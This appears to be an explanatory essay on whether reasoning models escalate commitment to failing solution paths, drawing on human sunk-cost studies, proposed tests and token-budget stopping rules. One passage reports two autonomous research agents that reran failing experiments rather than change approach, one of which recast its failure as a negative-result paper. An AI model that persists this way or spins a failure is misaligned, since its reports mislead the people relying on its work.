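# Do reasoning models show escalation of commitment to failing solution paths?

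## What would count as escalation of commitment in a chain of thought?

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue a failing course of action, or invest more in it, because of what one has already invested. Researchers in psychology and management have studied it since the 1970s, mostly in people deciding how to allocate money. The description might also fit reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. These models can start on a wrong approach and spend most of their effort developing it.

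*Thinking Traps in Long Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes one such case. In the twelfth segment of its reasoning on a geometry problem (a segment is roughly a paragraph), a model wrongly assumed that the corners of a polygon all lay on one circle. Points on a common circle obey many rules about angles, so the model could infer a lot from this assumption, and its later reasoning depended on it. In failures of this kind, the model often does stop to check its work or try another method, but the check relies on the same assumption and so misses the error. When the researchers' software cut the text just before the assumption and let the model continue from there, the model worked out the shape afresh and reached the right answer.

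The mistake is a common one. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) lists invented geometric relations, including unproved circles, among the most frequent first errors in models' geometry. The model's behavior after the mistake is more interesting because it could be escalation of commitment or have one of several more mundane explanations. We need some terms to tell these apart.

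### How a reasoning model works

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for each possible next token, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before the answer. The full text of one chain of thought is a trace, and researchers usually measure the model's effort by the trace's length in tokens. The prefix is the part of the trace written so far, and everything that comes next depends on it. The model carries nothing else forward from its earlier work, apart from internal values that it computed from that same text.

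Because the draws are random, one question can produce many different traces. Researchers therefore run the model on the same question, say, thirty times and count the correct answers. They can also freeze a prefix of a trace and have the model finish it repeatedly. Chen and colleagues drew 36 continuations per trace this way to estimate how often a model recovers after its reasoning goes wrong.

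A model can leave a path by backtracking, which means rejecting an earlier step and resuming from a point before it, or by restarting, which means abandoning the whole attempt and solving the problem again from the question alone. When a model backtracks by itself, the rejected step stays in the prefix and can still influence what follows. The old attempt also stays there when a model writes "let me start over", so a strict restart requires a prefix that contains only the question. The cut in the geometry case was somewhere between backtracking and restarting, because it deleted the wrong step and everything after it but kept the earlier work.

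Models acquire these habits largely through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the kinds of attempt that score well more likely. With an outcome reward, the score depends only on whether the final answer is correct, so an attempt that uses ten thousand tokens on a dead end before reaching the correct answer gets the same score as one that goes straight there. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement learning meant to improve their reasoning.

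### Escalation and the sunk cost effect

Kelly and Milkman, in *Escalation of Commitment*, describe a decision maker who discovers that her chosen course is failing. She can pull out what remains and invest it elsewhere, or she can stay and hope. Escalation is staying when objective evidence suggests that this is unwise. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, apply almost the same idea to language models. They define escalation as persisting with a decision because of prior investments, even though new evidence shows a flaw and more investment is unlikely to help. The prior investments must be the reason for persisting, so someone who stays in a failing project out of laziness or under orders is not escalating.

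The sunk cost effect is narrower than escalation of commitment. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, define it as a greater tendency to continue something once one has put money, effort or time into it. In their example, two friends have tickets to a football game. One won his in a radio contest and the other paid $12. When a blizzard begins, the contest winner decides that the game is not worth the snow, but his friend does not want to waste the $12. The $12 is gone whether or not he goes, and both friends face the same snow, so if they like football equally, they differ only in the past payment.

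*On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making* (Roth, Robbert and Straus, 2014) treats this effect as one of several drivers of escalation. Another is the wish to justify an earlier decision, so a person's investment can include reputation as well as money. The paper also separates two kinds of choice that the literature had tended to mix. Whether to use the football ticket is a utilization decision, because the ticket is already paid for and the owner only has to decide whether to use it. Whether to finish a half-built aircraft is a progress decision, because finishing it takes more money and an unfinished aircraft is worth little.

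A chain of thought is much more like the aircraft case than the ticket case. The model has already used computation on the tokens it has written, continuing requires more, and a path usually yields nothing until it reaches an answer. This similarity makes a chain of thought harder to study than the ticket case, because past work on a project often changes what remains to be done. There may therefore be a good reason to treat a nearly finished path differently from one just begun.

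### Four things that look like escalation

A model may continue down a wrong path because it hasn't noticed its error, which is not escalation of commitment. *Memorize Theorems, Not Instances* (2026) reports that the words "right triangle" in a problem frequently led models to apply the Pythagorean theorem even when the triangle had no 90° angle. The reasoning that follows such a step need not show any sign of trouble. The circle case may well be an unnoticed error too, since a check that relies on the faulty assumption fits that explanation as well as it fits commitment.

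In other cases, the evidence of failure is clear and the model has no better idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two agents, AI systems that ran a research project on their own, whose behavior looked much like the human pattern. When their reviews of their own work kept coming back negative, they reran experiments and added checks, but neither dropped its approach and started again. One of them, after its early attempts to build a detector had failed, argued that no such detector could exist and wrote a paper on the negative result. The agents had a way out, since they could launch helper agents with no record of the failing approach, and they routinely used such helpers for other purposes. However, the set-up required each agent to produce a paper and did not let it end by reporting that it had found no solution. And if the same agent would have done no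 better with a fresh approach, it lost nothing by staying with the old one.

Escalation of commitment is most easily confused with path dependence, meaning any influence of earlier text on later text. Every language model shows path dependence all the time, by construction. For example, a trace that names an angle θ goes on calling it θ. If the prefix states that four points lie on a circle, the later text will tend to treat this as given, and it might do so equally whether the model had written ten tokens or ten thousand about the consequences. A sunk cost effect in a model would have to be a special kind of path dependence, because past effort can affect the model only as text in the prefix. To identify such an effect, we need to determine which property of that text matters. It could be the mere presence of a claim, the length of the prefix, or the amount of work the prefix records on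 this particular path.

Experimenters can partly separate these explanations. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave models that answer questions by searching documents a ready-made history of ten search steps down a dead end. A second history had the same number of steps and was within 5% of the same length, but its searches found only neutral documents. If length alone kept a model on its path, the two histories should have the same effect. However, the dead-end history differs from the neutral one in subject matter as well as in the effort it records, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of effort.

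Finally, persistence can be the right choice. Arkes and Blumer discuss a person who has waited a long time for a bus and wonders whether to take a taxi. The time spent waiting looks like a sunk cost, but each further minute makes the bus more likely to come, so Arkes and Blumer accept that waiting is not a pure demonstration of the sunk cost effect. Similar cases are common in mathematics, where a model that has worked through three quarters of a long case analysis may do better to finish than to look for an elegant alternative. Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, notes that further thought on a hard problem can remain worthwhile as long as the search still seems promising. Roth and colleagues report that some researchers think human studies have often confused the sunk cost effect with a project completion effect, in which people push on because the end is near.

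### Four tests

To separate escalation from these neighbours, one can put four tests to any piece of evidence about models:

1. Better exit: the model stays on its path although leaving would give it better prospects.
2. Past investment: the tendency to stay grows with the work already done on the path, when prospects are held equal.
3. Negative feedback: the tendency survives clear evidence that the path is failing.
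4. Ownership: the tendency is stronger when the path is the model's own.

The better exit and past investment criteria are essential because the definition requires the course to be failing and past investment to be the cause of staying.

The better-exit test is unusually practical for models because a researcher can sample repeatedly from the same starting point, whereas an investor can't restart the same project a hundred times. The researcher freezes a prefix of the chain of thought, samples many continuations from it and as many fresh attempts at the same problem, and compares the shares that are correct. The comparison should also count the compute used by starting over. A model that meets only this test is stuck, which may waste a lot of compute and be well worth fixing, but the cause could be an unnoticed error or a misleading sentence in the prefix rather than escalation of commitment.

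The past-investment test requires prefixes that contain different amounts of work but are equally likely to succeed. Roth and colleagues cite an experiment by Garland in which people's willingness to put more money into a project rose linearly with the share of the budget already spent. This suggests that past investment matters, but a project that has used most of its budget may also be close to completion. Comparing a model's short prefix with a long one would have the same problem if it ignored that the long one is nearer to an answer. A model that favours the path with more work behind it when both options are equally good would pass this test but could still fail the first. It would show a sunk cost effect, but not yet escalation in a failing course.

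Negative feedback and ownership of the initial choice make a case more like human escalation, but the definition requires neither. A solution path can fail without anyone pointing it out. In Barry Staw's classic experiment, published in 1976, people were most likely to escalate when they had made the first investment themselves and it had gone badly. For a model, the bad result can be a failed program test or an explicit statement that the method does not work. Such feedback also makes it much less plausible that the model continued only because it had not noticed the error.

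Ownership is the least settled of the four, even in people. Arkes and Blumer found only equivocal support for the idea that personal involvement strengthens the sunk cost effect, so a model that ignored ownership could still escalate. It is also less clear what ownership would mean for a model. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) presents a past decision and evidence against it, attributes the decision either to the model or to another actor, and asks how strongly the model intends to change it. Xiao and Yu likewise present identical notes either as the model's own work so far or as a previous assistant's notes. Both designs vary only the attribution. A model's only record of having written its prefix is the prefix itself, and an experimenter can insert text that the model never produced. A model might still be more committed to work it generated than to work merely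 attributed to it, for instance because it was likely to write that sort of text anyway, but varying the attribution cannot test this.

The circle case establishes little on these tests. Leaving the path led to a correct answer, which is some evidence that a better option was available, but this is only one example. The case doesn't compare a little work with a lot of work built on the same assumption, so it cannot show that past investment caused the persistence.

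### Behaviour and motive

Researchers usually explain escalation in people by their motives. Arkes and Blumer point to the desire not to appear wasteful, and to the way people in a losing position take risks to escape a certain loss. Others emphasise the wish to justify oneself. A model that passed all four tests would have behaved as people do, but this would not be evidence that it feels pride or regret, or that it is averse to losses, because the same behaviour can have other causes. Barkett and colleagues suggest that models may pick up human tendencies from the human writing they learn from. Training rewards could also produce persistence without any influence from human psychology.

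Xiao and Yu use the cautious term "behavioral signatures" for changes in what a model searches for, opens and answers. Wang gives a reason for this caution. Problems that take people longer also tend to draw longer traces from reasoning models, but this apparent similarity in how they respond to difficulty doesn't extend to which of their attempts run long. Of the four tests, ownership bears most directly on motive, because pride should attach mainly to one's own decisions. If a model stays just as long on a dead end that it believes someone else began, self-justification is a poor explanation.

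## What have experiments with people shown?

In most human experiments, participants read about a project, learn that it is going badly and decide whether to keep paying for it. Fewer experiments use real tickets, waiting or puzzles, and some of these resemble a chain of thought more closely.

### Staw's investment task

*Knee-deep in the big muddy* (Staw, 1976) tested whether people put more money into a failing choice to justify having made it. Staw gave business students a case study of a company with falling earnings and had them pick one of its two main divisions, consumer products or industrial products, to receive $10 million for research and development. Half then read that their division had prospered over the following years, and half read that it had declined. Finally, they split another $20 million between the two divisions. Other students made only this last decision, after reading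 that an earlier manager had made the first choice and that the chosen division had either prospered or declined.

Students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it go badly gave the division they had chosen about $13 million on average. In each of the other three groups, the division chosen earlier got about $8 million to $9 million, a little less than half of the available money, so neither responsibility nor bad results had much effect alone.

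Every student faced the same earlier investment, so this experiment can't show whether commitment grows with the amount invested. It is relevant to the ownership and negative-feedback tests. The students who gave the weak division more money may not have made a mistake, since a weak division might be the one that most needs research money.

*Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* (2023) describes another problem with responsibility as an explanation. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues argued that people who choose a division usually think it is the better one and may still think so after a bad result, while people who inherit the choice have no such preference on average. In their data, preference for the original option fully explained the effect of responsibility. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) pooled the research on what drives escalation and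 found a smaller role for preference, too small to replace responsibility as an explanation. It also found no difference in escalation between studies in which participants made the first decision themselves and studies that assigned it to them, which is hard to explain on either account. The same ambiguity would affect any version of the task that researchers give to a language model.

### Money already spent

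Arkes and Blumer varied whether money had already been spent. In their best-known question, the participant is president of an airline company that has put $10 million into developing a plane that radar can't detect. When the project is 90% complete, a competitor starts selling a plane that does the same thing and is faster and cheaper to run. Of 48 people, 41 (85%) said the company should spend the last 10% of its research funds to finish its plane. Another group read that an employee had proposed using the last $1 million of research funds to start developing such a plane, when the competitor's was already on sale. Only 10 of 60 (17%) said the company should do it.

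The gap is large, but the two groups faced different prospects. The first group could spend about $1 million more to finish a $10 million plane. The second would spend $1 million on a $1 million plane, which might well be worse. Arkes and Blumer noticed this and reran the second version with a budget of $10 million, and again 10 of 60 said yes. But now the group without past spending had to pay ten times as much as the first group to get a finished plane. The result is still suggestive, because both planes look like bad investments given the competition, but it doesn't isolate the effect of past investment because the groups' future prospects also differed.

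In an experiment at Ohio University's theatre, researchers charged the first 60 people to buy a season ticket $15 (the full price), $13 or $8, in a random order set beforehand. The tickets were otherwise identical. The researchers excluded six people who had bought as couples, which left 54. Over the first five plays, those who paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, compared with 3.32 for those who paid $13 and 3.29 for those who paid $8. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

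This is a much better kind of evidence than the aircraft question, but it is weak. Each group had fewer than twenty people, and the differences were significant only on one-tailed tests, which look for an effect only in the predicted direction. A $2 discount also reduced attendance as much as a $7 discount, which is odd if attendance depends on the amount spent. A larger field experiment by Ashraf and colleagues, described by Roth and colleagues, varied the price of a water purification product in Zambia and found that price had no effect on how much households used it.

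### Why people stay

Staw attributes escalation to self-justification. *Vicarious entrapment* describes the mechanism. People like to think well of themselves, failure threatens this, and investing more offers a chance to prove that the first decision was right. If so, people should escalate much less when somebody else made the first decision. The aircraft question gives this some support. When Arkes and Blumer described the company in the third person, the share who would finish the plane fell from 85% to 64%. But 64% is still far above the 5% who would start the plane in the matching version, so personal involvement can't fully explain escalation.

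Arkes and Blumer also draw on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk. It holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further dollar lost hurts less than the one before. The economist Richard Thaler applied this to the football game in the blizzard. Suppose, for illustration, that losing x dollars hurts by the square root of x, and that sitting in the snow is as unpleasant as losing $9, so it hurts by 3 units. If the game gives 3 units of pleasure, a fan with a free ticket is indifferent between going and staying home.

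If the fan who paid $12 stays at home, his loss is the square root of 12, or about 3.5 units. If he goes, the snow raises his loss to the equivalent of $21, whose square root is about 4.6. Subtracting the 3 units of pleasure leaves a loss of about 1.6, so he goes. He cares no more about football than his friend does, but the snow hurts him less because he already feels $12 down. The argument works only if he still counts the $12 as a loss when he decides. If he started again from zero, he would be indifferent too.

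Prospect theory doesn't explain why people still count a past loss when they make a new decision. Arkes and Blumer suggest they do so because stopping would mean admitting waste. In one of their questions, you buy a TV dinner for $3 and later an identical one for $5. Both are hot when your guest cancels, and you can eat only one. The outcome is the same whichever you eat, and 66 people had no preference, but 21 chose the $5 dinner and only 2 chose the $3 one. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste* repeated three studies from Arkes's later work on the same idea and reproduced the results of two. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

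Another explanation is that people want to finish what is nearly finished. In the aircraft question, this can't be separated from the effect of money already spent, because the project was also 90% complete. In 1993, Conlon and Garland varied the money spent and the degree of completion independently, and found that completion had a much stronger influence on whether people would continue.

Past spending may also change what people believe about the future. Arkes and Blumer asked new participants how likely the plane was to succeed financially. Those who had already spent the money put the chance at 41% on average, against 34% for those who had not. Arkes and Blumer could not tell whether this optimism led people to continue or people became optimistic to justify continuing. Either way, someone can continue because of past spending while sincerely believing that the prospects are good.

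### How large and reliable is the effect?

Roth and colleagues combined 100 effect sizes from studies that manipulated past spending. On average, high sunk costs moved people's choices towards the option they had paid for by 0.50 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.63). If responses follow a bell curve, the average person with high sunk costs leans further towards continuing than about 69% of people with low or no sunk costs. The effect was 0.58 for utilization decisions, such as whether to use a ticket, and 0.44 for progress decisions, such as whether to finish building a plane. The difference was not statistically significant.

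The figure for progress decisions is the relevant one for a reasoning trace, but it is also the less trustworthy. Roth and colleagues warn that they had to use net effects, which can include other influences such as closeness to completion. Results also varied far more between studies than chance would produce. A longer delay between the first payment and the later decision weakened the sunk cost effect for things people had already bought but strengthened it for projects still under way.

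Staw's result has replicated less reliably. Singer and Singer (1986), in *Individual Differences and the Escalation of Commitment Paradigm*, found no escalation in his condition of high responsibility and negative feedback. Białek and colleagues (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, tried to replicate the experiment with 365 participants and found instead that people invested more in the more promising projects. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), a preregistered study, found partial support. Staw's four averages are therefore not a fixed human standard that a model either meets or fails.

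Responsibility does seem to matter in some tasks with real stakes. The experiments in *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* used a simplified poker game against a computer. At each stage, players could spend points to reveal another shared card or keep their remaining points and leave the round. The researchers could judge whether continuing was wise by calculating the probability of losing from the visible cards. In the first experiment, 51 people played 100 rounds each. In half of the rounds, the computer had already made some of the investments when the player took over. Players were more likely to continue after their own investments than after the computer's, after controlling for the probability of losing.

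But they became less likely to continue as the number of earlier investments rose. This looks like the opposite of a sunk cost effect, but each new card cost twice as much as the one before, which gave players a good reason to leave. Players in the poker experiments also made the opposite error, leaving a good hand too soon, and did so more often when they were not responsible for the earlier investments. So responsibility made people more likely to stay, whether or not staying was a good idea.

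### Time and effort

A reasoning model uses tokens, which are more like time or effort than money. Roth and colleagues left out studies of time and effort unless the study gave an hourly wage or similar rate, so their estimate of half a standard deviation is little evidence about them. The best-known comparison, a set of experiments by Dilip Soman from 2001, suggests that sunk time affects people's decisions less than sunk money does. Petrov, Chan and colleagues (2023) set out to replicate those experiments in *Sunk Cost Effects for Time Versus Money*.

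Animal experiments can measure effort directly. In *Parametric shift from rational to irrational decisions in mice*, mice could earn a reward by pressing on one side of the apparatus, but the number of presses required kept growing. The mice often returned to that side after the reward was no longer worth the effort, then kept pressing until they got it. The researchers compared how often mice finished when they had the same number of presses left but had already made different numbers.

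In the most ambitious work of this kind, Brian Sweis and colleagues (2018) put mice, rats and people through closely matched tasks. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) explains how the tasks work. A mouse or rat runs around a loop of four "restaurants", each serving a different flavour of food. The pitch of a tone signals how long the animal would have to wait, between 1 and 30 seconds. If it accepts, the countdown begins, but it can still quit at any moment and try the next restaurant. People do the same with short videos and a download bar. Session time is limited, so waiting for one reward leaves less time to earn others.

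Sweis and colleagues concluded that mice, rats and people are all sensitive to sunk costs. With 10 seconds left before the same reward, all three species were more likely to finish waiting if they had already waited longer. For example, they were more likely to finish if they had accepted a 25-second wait and waited 15 seconds than if they had accepted a 15-second wait and waited 5.

This effect came only from time spent waiting after accepting an offer, not from time spent deciding whether to accept it. A chain of thought is hard to classify as either, because a model uses the same tokens to consider a path and to make progress along it.

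### Why long waits can mislead

In *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents*, Ott, Masset and colleagues (2021) objected that the long waits came from a selected sample. They give the example of an economist in a coffee queue whose desire for coffee varies from day to day. The days on which she has already queued for a long time will mostly be days on which she badly wanted coffee from the start. She is more likely to stay to the end on those days, even if she ignores the time already spent.

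A small example shows how this can produce the result that Sweis and colleagues found. Suppose an animal is hungry on half of its trials and will then wait up to 30 seconds for food. On the other half, it is less hungry and will wait only up to 20 seconds. It accepts an offer if the wait is shorter than its current limit. When 10 seconds remain, a distraction lowers its limit by 15 seconds on half of the trials. It quits if the remaining wait is now longer than its limit. None of these rules depends on the time already spent.

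Now give it 100 offers of each length, divided evenly between the two levels of hunger:

| | 15-second offer | 25-second offer |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted when hungry | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted when less hungry | 50 | 0 |
| Time already waited with 10 seconds left | 5 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Quit after a distraction | 25 | 0 |
| Waited to the end | 75 of 100 (75%) | 50 of 50 (100%) |

Suppose the animal has 10 seconds left to wait. When it is less hungry, a distraction lowers its limit from 20 seconds to 5, so it leaves. When it is hungrier, the limit falls from 30 seconds to 15, so it stays. The animal therefore finishes 75% of the time after waiting 5 seconds and 100% of the time after waiting 15. This difference arises because the longer offer has filtered out the trials on which the animal was less hungry, but it looks just like a sunk cost effect.

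Ott and colleagues built a fuller version in which willingness to wait varies randomly between trials and drifts from second to second. A simulated agent that ignored past waiting reproduced the main pattern in the data. They thought direct evidence that animals are sensitive to sunk costs was still lacking.

Redish and colleagues, who include Sweis, replied that selection was not the only cause. They agreed that the model generates the pattern, but when they changed it so that the agent accepted every offer, which weakens the selection, the pattern stayed just as strong. In the real data, they found the effect mainly on bad deals, where the remaining wait was longer than the subject would normally accept. They interpret this as subjects reconsidering a mistake and being reluctant to waste the time they had put in.

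The reply does not justify the original inference. Even when agents accept every offer, some selection remains, because those whose willingness drops still quit during the wait. In Redish and colleagues' own simulations, the agent in Ott's model also shows a larger effect on bad deals, although it has no rule about past waiting. The animals may well honour sunk costs, but this task can't distinguish that from varying motivation.

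Ott and colleagues propose an experiment to break the link between the original offer and the time left to wait. At a random moment during the wait, the experimenter would replace the remaining time with a new, randomly chosen one. In simulations, the false effect disappeared, and a real one appeared when they made the agent's willingness to wait grow with each second it had waited. The method assumes that the subject forgets the first offer and judges only the new one, which people may not do.

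The same lesson applies to reasoning traces. If a researcher groups traces by how long they have run, the groups of longer traces will exclude those that reached an answer early. The remaining traces may differ in difficulty or approach, and either difference could make the model look more committed.

### When a familiar idea blocks a better one

None of these tasks involves solving a problem. The closest human match to a model on a wrong solution path is probably the *Einstellung* (German for "mental set") effect, in which a familiar method keeps people from finding a better one. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. With jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units, people can measure 100 by filling the largest jar, then pouring from it to fill the 21 once and the 3 twice. After several puzzles with the same solution, participants got jars of 23, 49 and 3 and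 a target of 20. The old method works, but so does pouring 3 out of 23. Most practised participants used the long method, whereas people without the practice usually saw the short one. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25, the old method fails, and many practised participants did not find the solution, which is to pour 3 out of 28.

In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet showed strong chess players a position and asked them to find the quickest win. The position contained a well-known winning pattern, the smothered mate, in which the losing king can't escape because its own pieces surround it. It also contained a shorter, less familiar win. Players who spotted the smothered mate tended to miss the shorter win. When the researchers changed the position slightly so that the smothered mate no longer worked, comparable players found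 the shorter win.

The researchers also tracked the players' eye movements. After finding the familiar solution, players said they were looking for a better one, but their gaze kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. Bilalić and colleagues argue that the first idea directs attention to information that fits it and away from information that doesn't, so players believe they are searching openly when they are not.

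This closely resembles the geometry case, in which the model checked its work using the same faulty assumption. The smothered mate got in the way because it came first and was familiar, and the players sincerely but wrongly reported looking elsewhere. This is not a sunk cost effect, since they had invested perhaps a few seconds in the idea and had no reputation to defend. A model that writes "let me try a different approach" and then reuses its old assumption may be showing something like Einstellung, which would meet the better-exit test but not the past-investment test.

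### What helps people stop

Knowing about sunk costs seems to do little to stop people from being swayed by them. Arkes and Blumer asked people to imagine that they had paid $100 for one ski trip and $50 for another that they expected to enjoy more, and then discovered that both were on the same weekend. Of 61 economics students who had studied sunk costs that semester, 20 chose the $100 trip, as did 22 of 61 psychology students who had never taken economics. Roth and colleagues also found no significant benefit from familiarity with economic decisions.

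Planning in advance how to make a decision looks more promising. In *Planning to deliberate thoroughly*, Doerflinger and colleagues (2017) had people form an if-then plan to think carefully at a critical point. People with such a plan were less likely to stick to a failing course in all three experiments, one with a standard escalation task and two with a card game based on poker. A related method is to set a minimum target at the start and change course if the project misses it. In *Deescalation strategies*, Simonson and Staw (1992) found that such targets reduced further investment.

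Simonson and Staw also reported that people escalated less when they were judged on how they made a decision rather than on how it turned out, which should remove some of the pressure to rescue a bad result. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2021 with materials as close to the original as possible and did not find the effect. They then ran a second experiment with a stronger version of the treatment, but the replication as a whole counts as a failure.

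Organisations can also hand the later decision to someone new. If self-justification drives escalation, a person who did not start the project should find it easier to stop. *Vicarious entrapment* cites three studies, including Staw's, in which removing personal responsibility reduced escalation. However, a 2022 replication by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt that examined a change of responsibility had mixed results. A handover may also have a drawback, since players in the poker experiments who took over someone else's investments more often left good hands too early.

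The harm from abandoning a promising project is easy to overlook if one studies only failing projects. Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester tested how innovation managers respond to having made either mistake, persisting with a bad project or abandoning a promising one, and found that the two affected their later escalation differently.

People may also have a social reason to persist. In *Staying the course*, Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2022) ran three preregistered experiments with 3,888 participants in total. Observers thought people were more trustworthy if they escalated, and entrusted them with 29% more money. This trust had some basis, since those who escalated later returned 15% more money than those who had pulled back. Escalating can therefore benefit someone's reputation even when it loses money on the project. However, people escalated just as often in private as in public, so they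 weren't simply trying to impress observers. Dorison and colleagues suggest that they may have internalised how others would judge them.

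## When is it right to abandon a line of reasoning?

To judge whether a model stayed on a path too long or left it too soon, we need to know what it should have done instead, which depends on how promising the path was at the time. A model can spend ten thousand tokens on an attempt that fails without having made a bad decision at any point.

### The stopping rule

Partway through a problem, a model can continue, restart or stop. The continuation success rate is the share of continuations sampled from the current prefix that reach the correct answer. The restart success rate is the share of fresh attempts at the problem that reach the correct answer. Both depend on how many tokens remain, because an attempt that runs out of tokens before answering fails.

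The model should multiply each option's success rate by the value of a correct answer, subtract the cost of the tokens that option would use, and compare both results with the value of stopping. It should then take whichever option is worth most. Stopping can have some value if the model abstains by saying it found no solution, since this spares the user a wrong answer.

This rule leaves out the tokens already used, because no choice can recover them. It does include the progress made with them, which can raise the continuation success rate and reduce the number of tokens needed to finish. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) measured how much a prefix can help Ministral-3. In all nine cases that allowed a matched comparison, continuing the model's own prefix beat a fresh attempt given as many tokens as the prefix and continuation combined, with a median advantage of 31 percentage points.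 Most of these cases were traces that had become likely to succeed by the last point tested, so they show the value of a good prefix but provide little evidence about a derailed one.

### A worked example

Suppose a fresh attempt at a problem takes 8,000 tokens and succeeds 60% of the time. The model has spent 6,000 tokens on its current attempt and needs 2,000 more to finish. If it has 8,000 tokens left, it can finish or restart, but not both. If it has 10,000 left and can check its answer, it can finish the current attempt and still restart if the answer is wrong.

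| Tokens left | Current prefix | Finish only | Restart at once | Finish, then restart if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Sound | 80% | 60% | No room |
| 8,000 | Derailed | 10% | 60% | No room |
| 10,000 | Sound | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| 10,000 | Derailed | 10% | 60% | 64% |

With 8,000 tokens left, the model should continue from the sound prefix but drop the derailed one, although both took 6,000 tokens to write. With 10,000 left, it does better to finish even the derailed attempt before starting again. That attempt succeeds 10% of the time, and in the other 90% of cases the model still has a 60% chance, so its overall chance of success is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.64. Finishing the attempt makes good use of 2,000 tokens that would not have been enough for anything else, though someone who saw only the trace might call it escalation because the attempt was very likely to fail.

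This changes if tokens are expensive. Finishing first uses 9,200 tokens on average, compared with 8,000 for restarting at once, so the extra four percentage points require 1,200 more tokens. That is worthwhile only if a correct answer is worth more than 30,000 tokens. If a correct answer is worth less than about 13,300 tokens and stopping has no penalty, the model should give up, because even a restart uses more tokens than it is worth on average.

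The comparison also assumes that restarting discards the old attempt. A system that saved that attempt, restarted, and returned to it if the fresh answer failed the check would also succeed 64% of the time and use only 8,800 tokens on average.

### Checking and independence

The 64% figure holds only if the check is reliable. If the check sometimes accepts a wrong answer, the model may stop with the derailed attempt's answer and never use its second chance. In this example, finishing first loses its advantage if the check accepts more than about 7% of wrong answers. A model that checks its own work can easily exceed that rate, as in the geometry case, where the check relied on the same false circle. Testing the answer with a separate program is much safer.

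The example also assumes the attempts are independent, so a fresh attempt still has a 60% chance of success after the first one fails. But the 60% could be an average over easy problems that the model always solves and hard ones that it never solves. In that case, one failure means the problem is hard and restarting won't help.

*Dynamic Restart Policies* (Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues, 2002) gives an example of how much this matters. Suppose a search program finishes in either 10 steps or 100, with equal probability. If the length of each run is independent of the last, the program should restart whenever it has no answer after 10 steps, which cuts the average from 55 steps to 20. If the length is a fixed property of the problem, a program that always restarts after 10 steps will never solve the long problems. In both cases, the only evidence at step 10 is that the program has not finished.

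### The value of computation

The stopping rule is a simple case of a more general theory that Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald set out in 1991. They treated thinking as an action with benefits and drawbacks. *Learning to select computations* (2017) explains that the value of a computation is the expected improvement in the final decision from doing it and then continuing optimally, minus a penalty for the computations involved. When no computation has positive value, the agent should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the same principle to chains of thought.

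"Continuing optimally" is hard to evaluate because the value of one step depends on all the steps that might follow. Russell and Wefald's earlier paper, *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, simplified the problem by valuing each step as if it were the last. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat a standard search method while examining far fewer positions, although they also showed that the simplification does not hold in general. It would work badly in the example above, where the next 1,000 tokens can't produce an answer whether the model continues or restarts. A model that valued only those tokens would give up, even with a sound prefix.

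Exact calculation isn't a practical alternative. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) notes that finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, and that a good reasoner may do worse by trying, since it would reach the same solution with more computation. Some thought about what to consider next can still help.

### When a long run is a reason to restart

Computer scientists have studied restarts most thoroughly in randomized search programs that always find a correct answer eventually but take an unpredictable amount of time. According to *Exploiting Heavy Tails in Training Times of Multilayer Perceptrons* (2007), for a restart to help, the expected remaining time must at some point be longer than the expected time of a completely new run. Time already spent matters here as evidence of how much time remains, because in some processes the expected remaining time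 increases the longer they run.

*When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) compares continuing with restarting for reasoning models. Let s(k) be the chance that an attempt succeeds within k blocks of reasoning. Continuing for h more blocks adds s(k + h) − s(k) to the overall success rate, while restarting the unfinished attempts for h blocks adds (1 − s(k)) × s(h). Suppose 30% of attempts succeed within 10 blocks. Restarting the other 70% for 10 blocks adds 0.70 × 0.30, or 21 percentage points, which brings the total to 51%. Continuing them for 10 more blocks is better if it would raise the total above 51%, and restarting is better if it would not reach 51%. The two are equal when the process is memoryless, meaning that each block has the same chance of success however many came before.

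The strongest case for restarting comes from heavy-tailed run times. Gomes, Selman and colleagues found them in many search problems (*Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, 2000). They ran a randomised program 10,000 times on the same partly filled grid, which it had to complete so that each symbol appeared once in every row and column. Half of the runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5% were still unfinished after 100,000 backtracks.

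With a heavy tail, the chance that a run lasts longer than x steps falls roughly in proportion to x^−α, where α is less than 2. This decline is much slower than in a bell curve. If α is 0.5, a run that has reached the tail has about a 71% chance of lasting at least twice as long as it already has, whether it has run for 1,000 steps or a million. Gomes and colleagues estimated α at between 0.10 and 0.67 in the eight cases they measured. If α is 1 or less, the theoretical average run time is infinite, although the number of possibilities in a real problem eventually limits it.

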